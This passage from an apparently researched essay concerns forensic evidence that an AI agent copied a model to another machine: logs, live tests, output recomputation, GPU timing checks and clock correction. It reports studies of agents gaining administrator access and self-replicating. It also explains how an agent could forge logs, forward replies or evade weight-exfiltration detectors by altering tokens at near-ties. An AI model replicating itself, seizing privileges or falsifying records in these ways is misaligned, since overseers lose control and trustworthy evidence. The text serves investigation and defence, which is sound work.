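Few machines keep all these records by default. Someone must switch on the tracing before the alleged load, but investigators usually arrive afterwards. Grcevski (2025), in *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF*, notes that engineers can start tracing CUDA calls while a GPU program is already running. An investigator who does this may record the copy answering its next prompt but will not recover a record of the load. Even then, OpenTelemetry's tool may not recover method names or database names for connections that opened before it started, according to its documentation.

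Supporters of the stricter view can reply that, if the server is still running, Linux can supply much of the chain without any tracing. It lists each process's parent, start time, open or mapped files and network ports, while the GPU driver lists the processes that hold GPU memory. The server may have closed the checkpoint after loading it, but the rest is often intact, so an investigator should save this information before anyone stops the process.

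The other reply is that tracing has low enough overhead for operators to leave it on. The overheads reported for AgentSight and AgentLoupe support this, as does the 0.2 to 3.5 percent that Cui and colleagues measured for Agent-Warden. However, ExecWeave's portable collector added 62 to 409 percent to the running time of workloads that handled many files and processes. Storage limits can also leave an operator without last week's records, even if tracing stays on. Ingero keeps its database under 10 gigabytes by default, which its developer says covers only a few hours of heavy GPU use if it records every event.

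The chain can also break when every log is on. Instead of starting a server, an agent can send a request to load the model to one that is already running. That server has a different parent, perhaps started weeks earlier, and its process ID appears nowhere in the agent's process tree. Wong and Chen's one test with real agents had a similar arrangement. Agents built with AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, used a small model on a local Ollama server. ExecWeave recorded the framework's process and its connection to Ollama. But it follows only the processes that the workload itself starts, so it would not record the file reads and GPU work of a separate Ollama server. All three of the links it made from agents to processes also led to the same framework process, so the process ID could not be used to distinguish the agents.

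A request ID can link an agent's request to the server process that handled it. The agent's software attaches an ID to the request, and the server writes the same ID in its log alongside its process ID. The investigator can then use the process ID to find the checkpoint and the GPU. Telegen already joins inference measurements to requests through a shared trace ID. This method works only if the server keeps the ID and both the agent's side and the server's side record it. It cannot recover events from before logging began, because they have no log entries.

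Wong and Chen caution that a shared request ID proves that two records concern the same request, not that one event caused another. A server asked to load a model might report success because the model was already in memory. It might also process several users' prompts in one batch, so the same GPU work serves all of them. Herschel uses token counts to tell batches apart, but the investigator would still need the server's record of which requests were in each batch. If the service runs at another company, local logs end at the network connection and only that company can supply the rest.

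These gaps make it unreasonable to require an identifier at every link. Such a rule would exclude many true reports simply because a harness failed to save a process ID. A more sensible rule is to use identifiers where they exist, match the remaining records by time and content, and state which method joins each pair. ExecWeave has a useful convention of grading each link by the type of evidence behind it and giving a finding the lowest grade among its supporting links. For example, an investigator may be able to trace a server from checkpoint to GPU by process ID but connect it to the agent only by time. The evidence that the server loaded the model is then strong, but the evidence that the agent was responsible is only as good as a time match.

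## The view that evidence must not depend on the suspect machine's logs

Process IDs and matching times help only if the records that contain them are genuine. Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit its process log, including the process IDs, delete its file-access records and reset its clock. On the strictest view, an investigator should therefore look for evidence that the machine's controller cannot easily fake, such as the alleged copy's answers to new questions or an outsider's measurements.

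On a single machine, one program can write all the records, and a careful forger would try to make them agree closely. This weakens the usual answer to worries about forgery, which is that a forger would have to make several records agree.

The problem is worse when an agent copies itself, because it may control the machine that receives the copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could install a working model on another computer. Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to that computer in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task. An agent with that access could alter almost any log stored there.

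Transcripts can be unreliable too. METR found spoofed tool calls, all of them small-scale tests, in over 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed from the OpenAI incident. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that GPU telemetry is no more reliable, because a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log.

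Sending each log entry to another machine as soon as it is written prevents the agent from changing it later, so entries logged before the agent gained control remain reliable. After that point, however, the compromised machine can send false entries.

### The live test

The most direct alternative is for the investigator to query the copy, by sending a request to the server that the agent claims to have started and checking whether a model answers. Faking a log entry takes almost no effort, but a sensible answer to a new question requires a working model somewhere.

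Researchers who study self-replication already use tests of this kind. In the Fudan University study *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to create a running copy of themselves in a second container, and gave each system ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model server and the agent program were both running in the new container and the agent replied to a tester's greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded in seven of their ten attempts.

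A greeting is a weak test because a much smaller model or even a fixed script could answer it. The check for running processes partly compensates, but it relies on the container's own process list. That is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers build the container and reset it before every attempt, but an investigator examining a machine that an agent has controlled for days has no assurance that the list is accurate.

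Air and colleagues tracked each run through eight milestones. The last two were starting vLLM on the destination machine and getting the replica to answer inference requests. Only the last counted as success. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent's model | Weights installed | Runs without refusal | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
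| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

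Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen weights instead, so their results measure how well they can install a model. Refusals also greatly affect some of the figures. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced an answering replica in only 15 percent of all attempts.

The milestones show why a live test is useful. Claude Opus 4.5 started a server in 26 runs, but the replica answered in only six of them. Across the three Claude models, 64 servers started and 37 answered. An investigator who treated the start of vLLM as proof of a working copy would have been wrong in the other 27 cases, even if the logs were accurate.

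In the typical successful run that Air and colleagues describe, the agent itself sends the test queries. Someone checking a disputed claim should send their own, because a reply that the agent reports is just another line in the transcript. The study also includes a harder test, in which each replica had to repeat the whole task on another machine. It would be very hard to mistake a fixed script for a copy that can do this. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three replicas on machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

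RepliBench's Recursive Replication task sets a similar standard, but most of the benchmark tests individual skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. As Air and colleagues point out, the benchmark never tests these skills in one continuous sequence. A high score therefore doesn't mean the agent ever made a copy from start to finish.

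A live test also gives little evidence of where the weights came from. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Replies from downloaded and copied weights would look the same, so the investigator would still need a file-access or network record to show that the agent had copied the weights.

### Recomputing saved outputs

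To find out which model produced a reply, an investigator can recompute the reply with a trusted copy of the checkpoint the agent reportedly used (the reference weights) and measure how closely the two match. This also works on replies saved earlier, provided they were stored outside the suspect machine.

Much of the recent work on this method has a different purpose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to catch an attacker who controls a company's inference server and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary replies. A separate server records every prompt, reply and random seed, and a trusted machine recomputes a random sample. Too many differences suggest tampering. An investigator of a self-copy would make the same comparison but look for a close match, which supports the claim that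 the named model wrote the text.

The check depends on how a model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. vLLM then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If *l* is a token's logit, *T* is the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the text is) and *g* is the random number, the server picks the token with the largest value of

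*l* / *T* + *g*

The seed fixes all the random numbers, so the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed should pick the same tokens. The verifier can pass the prompt and the saved reply through the model together, which gives the scores at every position at once, and then check whether each saved token had the highest total of score and random number. This is faster than generating the reply again one token at a time, and a difference at one position doesn't affect the comparison at later ones, because the model scores each position from the saved text before it.

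Honest runs don't match perfectly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs change the order depending on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in a batch. The effect is tiny, but if two tokens have totals of 5.0001 and 5.0000, it can reverse their ranking.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest replies from four open-weight models differed from the recomputation. The two differed at 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens, but because a reply contains many tokens, between 41 and 87 percent of replies had at least one difference. A rule that rejected any imperfect match would therefore reject most honest replies from some models.

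How much a mismatch matters depends on the gap between the two highest totals at that token. Roughly 10 to 40 percent of honest tokens differed where the totals were nearly tied, depending on the model, but fewer than 0.1 percent differed where the gap was widest. An investigator should therefore expect a few differences at near-ties from a true copy, while repeated differences at wide gaps suggest another model, another prompt or altered text.

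Rinberg and colleagues handle honest differences by estimating how likely each token was under the recorded seed and flagging very unlikely ones. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the method would limit a hidden leak to under 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic and slow the theft of the weights at least 200-fold. They give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1 percent) in their abstract, but as 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, an honest reply of 500 tokens would contain about five false flags at the higher rate, while only about one such reply in 20 would contain any at the lower rate.

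In the later study, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier rule classed as dangerous. This caused false alarms in at least 98 percent of harmless streams of 250 replies. The test is slightly unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine flags over time, but it shows that an investigator cannot reject a match because of one strange token.

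Their own method adds up weak evidence across replies. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each reply, multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch at a sufficiently wide gap and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a stake set from earlier replies. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. The researchers average the scores for seven different gap sizes and raise an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

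No harmless stream set off an alarm in their tests. The method caught every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. It did much worse against an attacker who knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties, and with one of the four models it never detected that attacker within 250 replies. The researchers built the streams by resampling a limited set of replies, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

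The 1 percent guarantee also requires the later replies to come from the same model, serving software and mix of prompts as the calibration. A company can arrange this for its own servers. An investigator may not know which GPU or version of vLLM the agent used, and would then have to calibrate on a reconstruction. The investigator also needs the seed, which a company can record by design but an agent's improvised server may not have saved. In a live test, the investigator can avoid needing the seed by setting the temperature to zero, so that the server always picks the token with the highest logit.

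Other methods don't need the seed. In TOPLOC, as Rinberg and colleagues describe it, the server saves a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's final hidden layer, just before the logits. A verifier runs the same text through reference weights and compares the fingerprints. Rinberg and colleagues object that a dishonest server could write any text it liked and compute a matching fingerprint afterwards. This is a serious flaw for a customer who wants to know how a reply was produced. It matters less for a self-copy, because the server would still have to run the text through the right weights, and the investigator mainly wants to know whether someone ran those weights.

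These comparisons can be sensitive enough to mislead an investigator. Rinberg and colleagues report that Token-DiFR, a seed-based method, can distinguish within 300 tokens between a model and a version of it with weights rounded to four bits. Its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen altered output would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9 percent of the time. An agent might round the weights to fit its copy onto a smaller GPU, and the copy would then fail a comparison with the original checkpoint even though the agent's account was true. An investigator who gets a poor match should try the common compressed versions before rejecting the agent's account.

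### Timing and performance measurements

Output checks identify a model, but they don't show which machine it ran on. Identifying the machine requires a measurement tied to its hardware, which Monfared and colleagues propose to obtain without trusting the machine's own telemetry. An outside computer sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. Even a host that falsifies its logs can't return a correct answer without first solving the puzzle.

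Three of their puzzles measure how busy the GPU is. The first requires searching many possible inputs to a hash function, the second requires a long chain of calculations that must run in order, and the third requires a series of large matrix multiplications. The researchers ran the first two on an NVIDIA T4 and the third on an H100. Each puzzle took longer when the GPU was also running a language model. In the hash test, a small model using about 2 gigabytes of memory caused a moderate delay, and a model using about 9 gigabytes caused a larger delay.

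The remaining test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The outside computer first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number and requests a hash that can be computed only by reading scattered parts of that data. If the host has moved the data to its own memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe. In the experiment, this added more than 350 milliseconds, making these responses easy to distinguish from those computed with the data still on the GPU. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-weight model, part of the data no longer fit on the GPU, and the delay made this detectable.

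An H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy that needs less than the 20 gigabytes the data leaves free could run without displacing it. The host might also keep the data on a second GPU. Monfared and colleagues suggest detecting this through rounding differences, which are characteristic of each GPU model but would not distinguish two cards of the same model. They do not give false-positive or false-negative rates for any of their tests, and they say the tests do not prove that a GPU executed a particular program correctly.

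*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying the work itself. The tool reads a GPU's performance counters, which track events such as instructions executed and memory accesses, while a program runs. It then compares the resulting pattern with patterns from trusted runs of the same program. Short marker operations before and after each GPU task mark where each comparison begins and ends.

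One test on a V100 used four image-recognition networks altered to skip part of their calculations. ShadowScope detected 95 percent of these runs on average and wrongly flagged 2 percent of normal ones. It detected 96 percent of runs with hijacked code in other programs, but with 9 percent false alarms, and the false-alarm rate reached 25 percent for a program whose tasks finished too quickly for the counters to follow. On an RTX 4060, it detected nearly all cases of two kinds of memory interference, with 4 percent false alarms. Other programs running at the same time made the patterns less alike, which could raise the false-alarm rate on a shared server.

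These results are of limited use on a suspect machine because Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the counters are trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the program on the host. Supporters of the strictest view reject both assumptions. A proposed version with the checks built into the GPU would depend less on them, but the researchers have tested it only in simulation. The tool also needs trusted runs for comparison, and the team did not test it on a large language model.

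An outsider can run Monfared's timing tests on an untrusted machine, but they show only that the GPU was busy or its memory full. ShadowScope can recognise a particular computation, but only if the machine's counters can be trusted. The host would find it difficult to falsify readings from a power meter on the supply line, but many different jobs draw similar power, so the readings, like the timing tests, would not show which job ran.

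### Forwarded replies and vanished machines

The main objection to a live test is that the machine may not have generated the reply. A short program can forward a prompt to a model elsewhere and return the answer. This is especially a problem for self-copies, because if the agent's own model is still available as a service, forwarded replies come from the same weights the agent claims to have copied, and recomputing them will give a near-perfect match. Pan and colleagues avoided a related problem by testing mainly open-weight models. They reasoned that a "copy" that calls a company's model over the internet would stop working once the company turned off its server.

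An investigator can apply the same reasoning by cutting the machine off from every network except a direct line to the investigator. A forwarding program will then fail, while a local model will continue to answer. The block has to be at a switch or firewall outside the machine, because the agent could fake a change to the machine's own settings. Saving the machine's memory and list of processes first is wise, in case the agent deletes the local model when it loses its connection.

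Where disconnection is impossible, the investigator could send prompts at random moments while running one of Monfared's puzzles on the GPU. If the puzzle slows down each time the model is answering and speeds up in between, the GPU is probably running the model. This partly answers the objection that timing tests show that a GPU is busy but not what it is computing, because the prompts link the slowdowns to the replies, and recomputing the replies identifies the model. But the idea is untested, and a determined host could defeat it by giving the GPU useless work whenever a prompt arrived.

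The other serious objection is that the machine may be gone before anyone can test it. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By then, someone may have shut down the rented machine and deleted its disk, and timing tests cannot measure a GPU's past activity.

A saved disk image is a partial remedy. Air and colleagues saved the state of successful replicas and later restarted them to continue their experiments. An investigator could likewise restart a replica from a cloud provider's backup and query its model. If the model answered, that would show that the agent had built a working installation, but not that the model had answered any requests before the restart.

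Replies that reached other people are better evidence of what happened at the time. If the copy sent messages to a website or another company's server, the recipients may still have the text, and an investigator can recompute it with reference weights. The cloud provider may also have records of network traffic and of which customer rented the GPU. The investigator must still trust someone's records, but only records that the agent could not have changed.

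Whether this much caution is justified depends on what the agent could do. An agent confined to an ordinary user account generally cannot rewrite the system's process log or the GPU driver's measurements, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss those records because an agent with more access could have forged them. The investigator should first establish which accounts the agent used and whether and when it gained administrator rights, preferably from records kept off the machine. Local logs from before it gained those rights deserve much more trust than later ones.

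## Whether events on different clocks can be put in order

To use only the log entries from before the agent gained administrator rights, an investigator has to identify them. The agent's login time may come from a firewall and the log entries from the compromised machine, which has its own clock. If the firewall's clock is 40 seconds fast, an entry that seems to come just before the login may have come after it. The same problem can affect any comparison of agent transcripts, file-access records and GPU telemetry.

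### What a timestamp refers to

Two timestamps for one event can differ even if every clock is perfect. Suppose a model's weights finish loading into GPU memory at 14:02:10. A monitoring program reads the GPU's memory use at 14:02:14, a collector on another machine fetches the reading at 14:02:29, and a database stores it at 14:02:31. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, normally labels a reading with the time it was fetched, so its chart would show the memory rise at 14:02:29, 19 seconds late. Some of this delay comes from the gap between the program's readings, but the rest depends only on which moment the software records as the timestamp.

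Server logs differ in the same way. By default, the Apache web server records when it received a request, while the nginx web server records when it wrote the log entry, after finishing the request. If a copied model takes 30 seconds to generate a reply, the two servers would log times 30 seconds apart for the same request.

A file's modification time normally shows when its contents last changed, but many copying and download tools can preserve the original file's time. A checkpoint that an agent copied this morning may therefore have a modification time from last year. Linux also keeps a change time, which the kernel sets from its own clock when the file's contents or attributes change. Ordinary copying tools can't preserve that time, so it is a better guide to when the copy was made. However, renaming the file or changing its permissions later will usually overwrite it.

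The time beside a tool call in a transcript may be when the model finished writing the call, when the harness ran the command or when the result came back. These moments are far apart if the command copies hundreds of gigabytes. The investigator can find out which time the harness records by having it run a command that prints the time, waits a minute and prints the time again.

Time zone errors are larger but easier to recognise. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gives the agents' actions in UTC, the international reference time, and its researchers' visits to OpenAI in Pacific Time. The first visit began at 6:30 pm on 29 July, which was 01:30 on 30 July in UTC. Current time zones differ from UTC by multiples of 15 minutes, so a difference of exactly seven hours between two logs suggests a zone error, while a difference of 2 hours 55 minutes and 10 seconds suggests a wrong clock.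 Local time is also ambiguous when summer time ends, because one hour occurs twice.

### Offset, drift and clock steps

The difference between what two clocks read at the same moment is their clock offset, which forensic researchers often call clock skew. Clock drift is the rate at which the offset changes. Engineers usually give it in parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is one microsecond per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a clock that runs 20 ppm fast gains

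86,400 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 1.728 seconds

a day, or about 12 seconds a week, if nothing corrects it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* gives a similar rule of thumb, that an error of 0.001 percent (10 ppm) adds up to nearly a second a day.

If the offset was θ₀ at time *t*₀ and the drift is *r*, the offset at a later time *t* is

θ(*t*) = θ₀ + *r*(*t* − *t*₀)

Mills (2010) includes a term for changes in drift in *NTPv4 Specification*, but notes that engineers ordinarily neglect it for computer clocks. An investigator who has measured the offset twice can therefore assume constant drift and estimate the offset at any time in between. If a server's clock was 40.0 seconds fast at noon on Monday and 41.7 seconds fast at noon on Tuesday, it was probably about 40.85 seconds fast at midnight.

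This estimate fails if something reset the clock in the meantime. Most computers set their clocks using NTP, which Mills describes. NTP software compares a machine's clock with those of time servers. It corrects a small error gradually, by making the clock run slightly fast or slow, but it can correct a large one in a single step. The log then repeats a range of times if the clock moved backward, or has a gap that looks like missing data if it moved forward.

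A step changes only the wall clock, which gives the date and time of day. Computers also have a monotonic clock, which counts upwards, usually from start-up, and never goes back while the machine is running. Kernel tracing tools often use it because it measures intervals correctly even if someone changes the wall clock. However, a monotonic reading such as 51,203.4 seconds has no date, and the count starts again after a restart. To convert the reading to a date and time, the investigator needs a record of both clocks at the same moment, from the same boot as the reading.

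Windows logs the change when its time service corrects the clock. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024), a study of how investigators can check a computer's clock after the fact, includes a log entry with the old time (11:29:03.926), the new time (15:22:59.610) and a count of system ticks that the correction did not affect. An investigator can tell from this entry alone that the wall clock jumped forward by 3 hours, 53 minutes and 55.7 seconds.

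Sequentially numbered records can show that a machine's clock jumped, even if the machine didn't log the jump. *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* (Sandvik, 2018) describes a Norwegian court case in which a phone's clock went back 24 hours during a period of great interest to the investigators. They discovered this from a database on the phone, in which the record numbers kept rising while the recorded times jumped back.

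Agents often work in containers or virtual machines, and the two keep time differently. Containers on one Linux machine share the host's wall clock, so the agent's commands, the file-access record and the GPU driver's readings may all use the same clock. Their order then needs no correction unless the clock stepped. A virtual machine has its own clock, which is controlled by the software that runs the virtual machine, according to NCC Group's *Time as an attack surface*. Vanini and colleagues note that VMware's software can reset a virtual machine's clock to match the host's after certain events, such as taking a snapshot. If an operator often pauses or restores a sandbox, its logs may therefore contain many small clock steps.

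How accurate clocks are depends on the machines. APNIC Labs' *What's the Time?* surveyed internet users' devices in the third quarter of 2018. Of about 202 million samples, 32 percent were within a second of the reference time, 57 percent were more than a second slow, and 11 percent were more than a second fast. In an older study, Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled more than 8,000 web servers for over six months and found about 74 percent within ten seconds of UTC. A server in a modern data centre usually runs NTP and should keep much better time, but an investigator should check this, especially for a machine that the agent rented or set up itself.

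### Measuring the offset from two messages

Two machines can measure their offset by exchanging messages, even though neither knows how long a message takes to arrive. Suppose machine A sends a message when its clock reads *T*₁, and machine B receives it when B's clock reads *T*₂. B replies at *T*₃ on its own clock, and A receives the reply at *T*₄ on A's. NTP estimates how far B's clock is ahead as

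θ = ((*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*T*₃ − *T*₄)) / 2

and the total time that the two messages spent in transit, called the round-trip delay, as

δ = (*T*₄ − *T*₁) − (*T*₃ − *T*₂)

The estimate is exact if both messages took equally long. Otherwise, it is wrong by at most half the round-trip delay.

For example, A sends at 100.0 seconds and B receives at 140.2. B replies at 141.0 and A receives at 101.3. B's clock reads 40.2 seconds ahead of A's on the first message and 39.7 on the second, so the estimated offset is the average, 39.95 seconds. A waited 1.3 seconds and B held the message for 0.8, which leaves a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds. The maximum error is half that delay, or 0.25 seconds, so B's clock is between 39.7 and 40.2 seconds ahead.

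These limits hold because a message can't arrive before it is sent. If B were more than 40.2 seconds ahead, it would have received A's message before A sent it. If B were less than 39.7 seconds ahead, A would have received the reply before B sent it. This assumes only that the clocks did not step or drift noticeably during the exchange and that the four times are the actual times of sending and receiving.

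The limits widen as time passes because NTP adds a growing allowance for clock drift to half the round-trip delay to get the maximum error from all causes. Mills gives 15 ppm as a typical allowance, which would raise the maximum error in the example from 0.25 to about 0.3 seconds after an hour and to about 1.5 seconds after a day.

An investigator can apply the same calculation to ordinary logs long afterward. When an agent sends a prompt to a model server, the agent's side may record when it sent the request and received the reply, and the server may record when it received the request and answered. Even if the reply took 30 seconds to generate, the limits are no wider, because the formula subtracts the time the server spent on it. The limits are wider if the server recorded only when it finished, as nginx would. In the example, an investigator who had only the 141.0 from B's log could still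 say that B's clock was between 39.7 and 41.0 seconds ahead.

Several exchanges can narrow the range more than one, because the true offset has to fall within the limits from each. If a second exchange a minute later gives limits of 39.9 and 40.6 seconds, the two together narrow the range to between 39.9 and 40.2 seconds. If a third gives limits of 41.0 and 41.4 seconds, no single offset fits all three, so either a clock jumped or the investigator paired a request with the wrong reply.

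### When the order of two events is certain

When the offset between two clocks is known only to within a range, each time on B's clock corresponds to an interval on A's. Timestamps establish the order of two events only if their corrected intervals do not overlap. Suppose B's clock is 39.7 to 40.2 seconds ahead of A's, A's log has a tool call at 200.0 seconds, and B's telemetry has a rise in GPU memory at 240.1. The rise happened between 199.9 and 200.4 on A's clock, so either event could have come first. A rise at 241.0 on B's clock would fall between 200.8 and 201.3 on A's, after the tool call. But if A's log drops fractions of a second, a tool call logged at 200 could have happened at any time from 200 up to 201, and the order is again uncertain.

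The other way to order events doesn't use clocks. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines what it means for one event to happen before another in a system whose processes communicate by messages. An event happens before any later event in the same process, and sending a message happens before receiving it. If *a* happens before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* happens before *c*.

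If no chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent. Neither could have affected the other through the system's messages, though they may have happened at different times. The events therefore have only a partial order. Lamport shows how to number all the events so that a cause always has a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number than another may also be concurrent with it.

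Lamport wrote mainly about networks but noted that a single computer can also be treated as a distributed system, with its processor, memory and input-output channels as separate processes. His definition fits a processor and a GPU well. In a true self-copy, each step from the tool call to the reply depends on the one before it, so their order is fixed even if every clock is wrong by hours.

It is hard to show that recorded events belong to the same causal chain. Causality puts the server's read before the rise in GPU memory use only if the weights in memory came from that read. An investigator needs an identifier or distinctive content to establish this. Two events may look concurrent only because nobody recorded the message between them. A causal order shows only that the earlier event could have influenced the later one.

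A causal chain can also date an event on a machine whose clock is useless. If the harness's clock shows that an agent sent a prompt at 14:05:00 and received the reply at 14:05:32, then the server generated the reply within those 32 seconds. This works only if the tool call waits for its result. A command that starts a server in the background may return at once, so it gives an earliest time for the load but no latest time. METR traced one message on the agents' board to a background process that posted it many hours after a tool call had started the process.

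### Correcting clocks after the fact

Usually nobody measured the offset while the alleged copy was running, so the investigator has to infer it from the remaining records. The result can decide a case, as in a Connecticut murder trial that Vanini and colleagues describe. The husband said that an intruder had killed his wife at about 9:05 in the morning, but her fitness tracker had recorded movement until 10:05. The defence argued that the tracker got the time from another device, whose clock might have been wrong. The prosecution's expert thought an hour's error very unlikely, and the jury convicted the husband in 2022.

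Investigators have long used web browsing to check a computer's clock, because it leaves times from the computer alongside times from outside servers. Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006), in *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, found that real computer clocks did not behave as investigators commonly assumed. They also showed that matching browser records against a second source of times could reveal how a clock had behaved over a period. According to Vanini and colleagues, the second source was the log of the internet provider's proxy server, which the web requests had passed through.

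*Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) describes a related check on captured network traffic. Web servers normally include the date and time in their response headers, and the method compares these times from several servers with the locally logged times. Even so, Vanini, Breitinger and Hargreaves (2023) say that researchers have worked much more on extracting timestamps than on judging their reliability.

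In a 2024 study, Vanini and colleagues call a record a time anchor if it has both a time from the computer's clock and a time for the same event from a reliable outside source. The difference between the two times is the clock's offset at that moment. Some events, such as a web search whose address contains the server's time, produce their own anchor. For events that don't, such as the creation of a file, the investigator has to rely on anchors before and after.

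To test the idea, the researchers made identical virtual machines, set the clock back on some of them and carried out the same actions on each. In the web-search experiment, they set one clock back by about 2 hours 55 minutes, and four browser records on that machine gave offsets between 2:55:02 and 2:55:13. The same four records on the machine with the correct clock gave differences of up to 41 seconds. Records this accurate can show that a clock is hours out, but they can't establish the order of a tool call and a memory rise that happened seconds apart.

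Some anchors were false. When the researchers reloaded the search page, its address still contained the time of the original search, which made the clock look 51 minutes fast on the machine where it was correct. Page addresses and cached pages can contain old times, so an investigator should look for several anchors from different sources that agree.

An event without an anchor of its own can have a wrong timestamp even when that timestamp falls between two good anchors. Suppose anchors at 10:00 and 10:05 both show that the clock was right. At 15:00 someone sets it back to 10:00, opens a file two minutes later and then restores the correct time. The file's access time will be 10:02, between the two anchors, although it was opened at 15:02. Vanini and colleagues therefore recommend also searching for time anomalies, which are signs within the system that its clock did not advance normally,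 such as a logged clock change, a numbered list whose times run backwards, or a scheduled synchronisation at the wrong interval.

Their file-creation experiment shows how much the anomalies matter. On the machine with the correct clock, the nearest anchors were 1 hour 36 minutes before the file's creation and 1 hour 11 minutes after it. The researchers rated this as weak evidence that the clock had been right, and raised the rating somewhat after a search found no anomalies. On the other machine, consecutive entries in the browser history went from 16:55:34 back to 13:21:29. Two Windows logs also recorded the clock going back and later forward, by 3 hours, 53 minutes and 55 seconds each time. (The paper gives the offset at the later anchor as about 2 hours 55 minutes, which seems to be a slip, since that figure belongs to the web-search experiment.)

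The experiments demonstrate the method but do not measure how often it succeeds. The researchers knew in advance which clocks they had changed and ran each scenario once. They searched for anchors by hand because Plaso, a common timeline tool, did not extract all the outside times they needed. They tested only clocks that someone had set back, and assumed that nobody had edited the timestamps themselves. An agent could also supply a false outside time from a server it controlled. Vanini and colleagues count a source as trustworthy only if the suspect has no access to it.

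Matching patterns of events can also reveal the offset between two clocks. Forensic Focus' *Sometimes it’s all about timing* describes charting a phone's records against the network provider's connection records and finding the offset at which the two patterns line up. An investigator could do the same with an agent's prompts and the bursts of GPU activity that follow. With 20 irregularly timed prompts, perhaps only one offset would line them all up with bursts.

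Aligning two clocks by matching events is risky if the offset comes from the match that the investigator wants to test. With one prompt and one burst of GPU activity, some offset will always make them coincide, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are related. With 20 of each, setting the offset from one pair leaves 19 others that could fail to match. It is safer to calculate the offset from events that don't bear on the claim, such as the agent's earlier downloads, and then apply it to the alleged load.

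### Transcripts without a time for each action

METR's transcripts from the OpenAI incident had only approximate start and end times. To date the actions in between, its researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the command "date" or receiving a web response with a fresh date in its header. An analysis agent wrote a program to find these moments. The program accepted a time only if it came from the right kind of tool call and result, and rejected times that conflicted with the transcript's order or its start and end times.

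These clock readings served as anchors, but they came from different clocks. The command "date" gives the time on the sandbox's own clock, while a web header gives an outside server's time. A transcript in which an agent did both in quick succession would have a time anchor in the full sense that Vanini and colleagues intend. METR notes that many of its anchors existed because agents had unintended internet access, so transcripts from a well-isolated sandbox would probably have fewer. METR sometimes also used the time of an agent's first post on the message board, but only if it could match the post to the command that created it and the result fitted the other anchors nearby.

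METR estimated the times between two anchors by counting messages, meaning the agent's actions and turns of reasoning. If message *m*₁ has a known time *t*₁ and message *m*₂ has a known time *t*₂, the estimated time of a message *m* between them is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

If message 40 is anchored at 14:00 and message 60 at 14:10, interpolation places message 50 at 14:05. For messages before the first anchor or after the last, METR extended the trend if at least four nearby anchors lay close to a straight line. Otherwise it interpolated to the approximate start or end time of the transcript. It also adjusted the method for reset containers, but OpenAI redacted the details.

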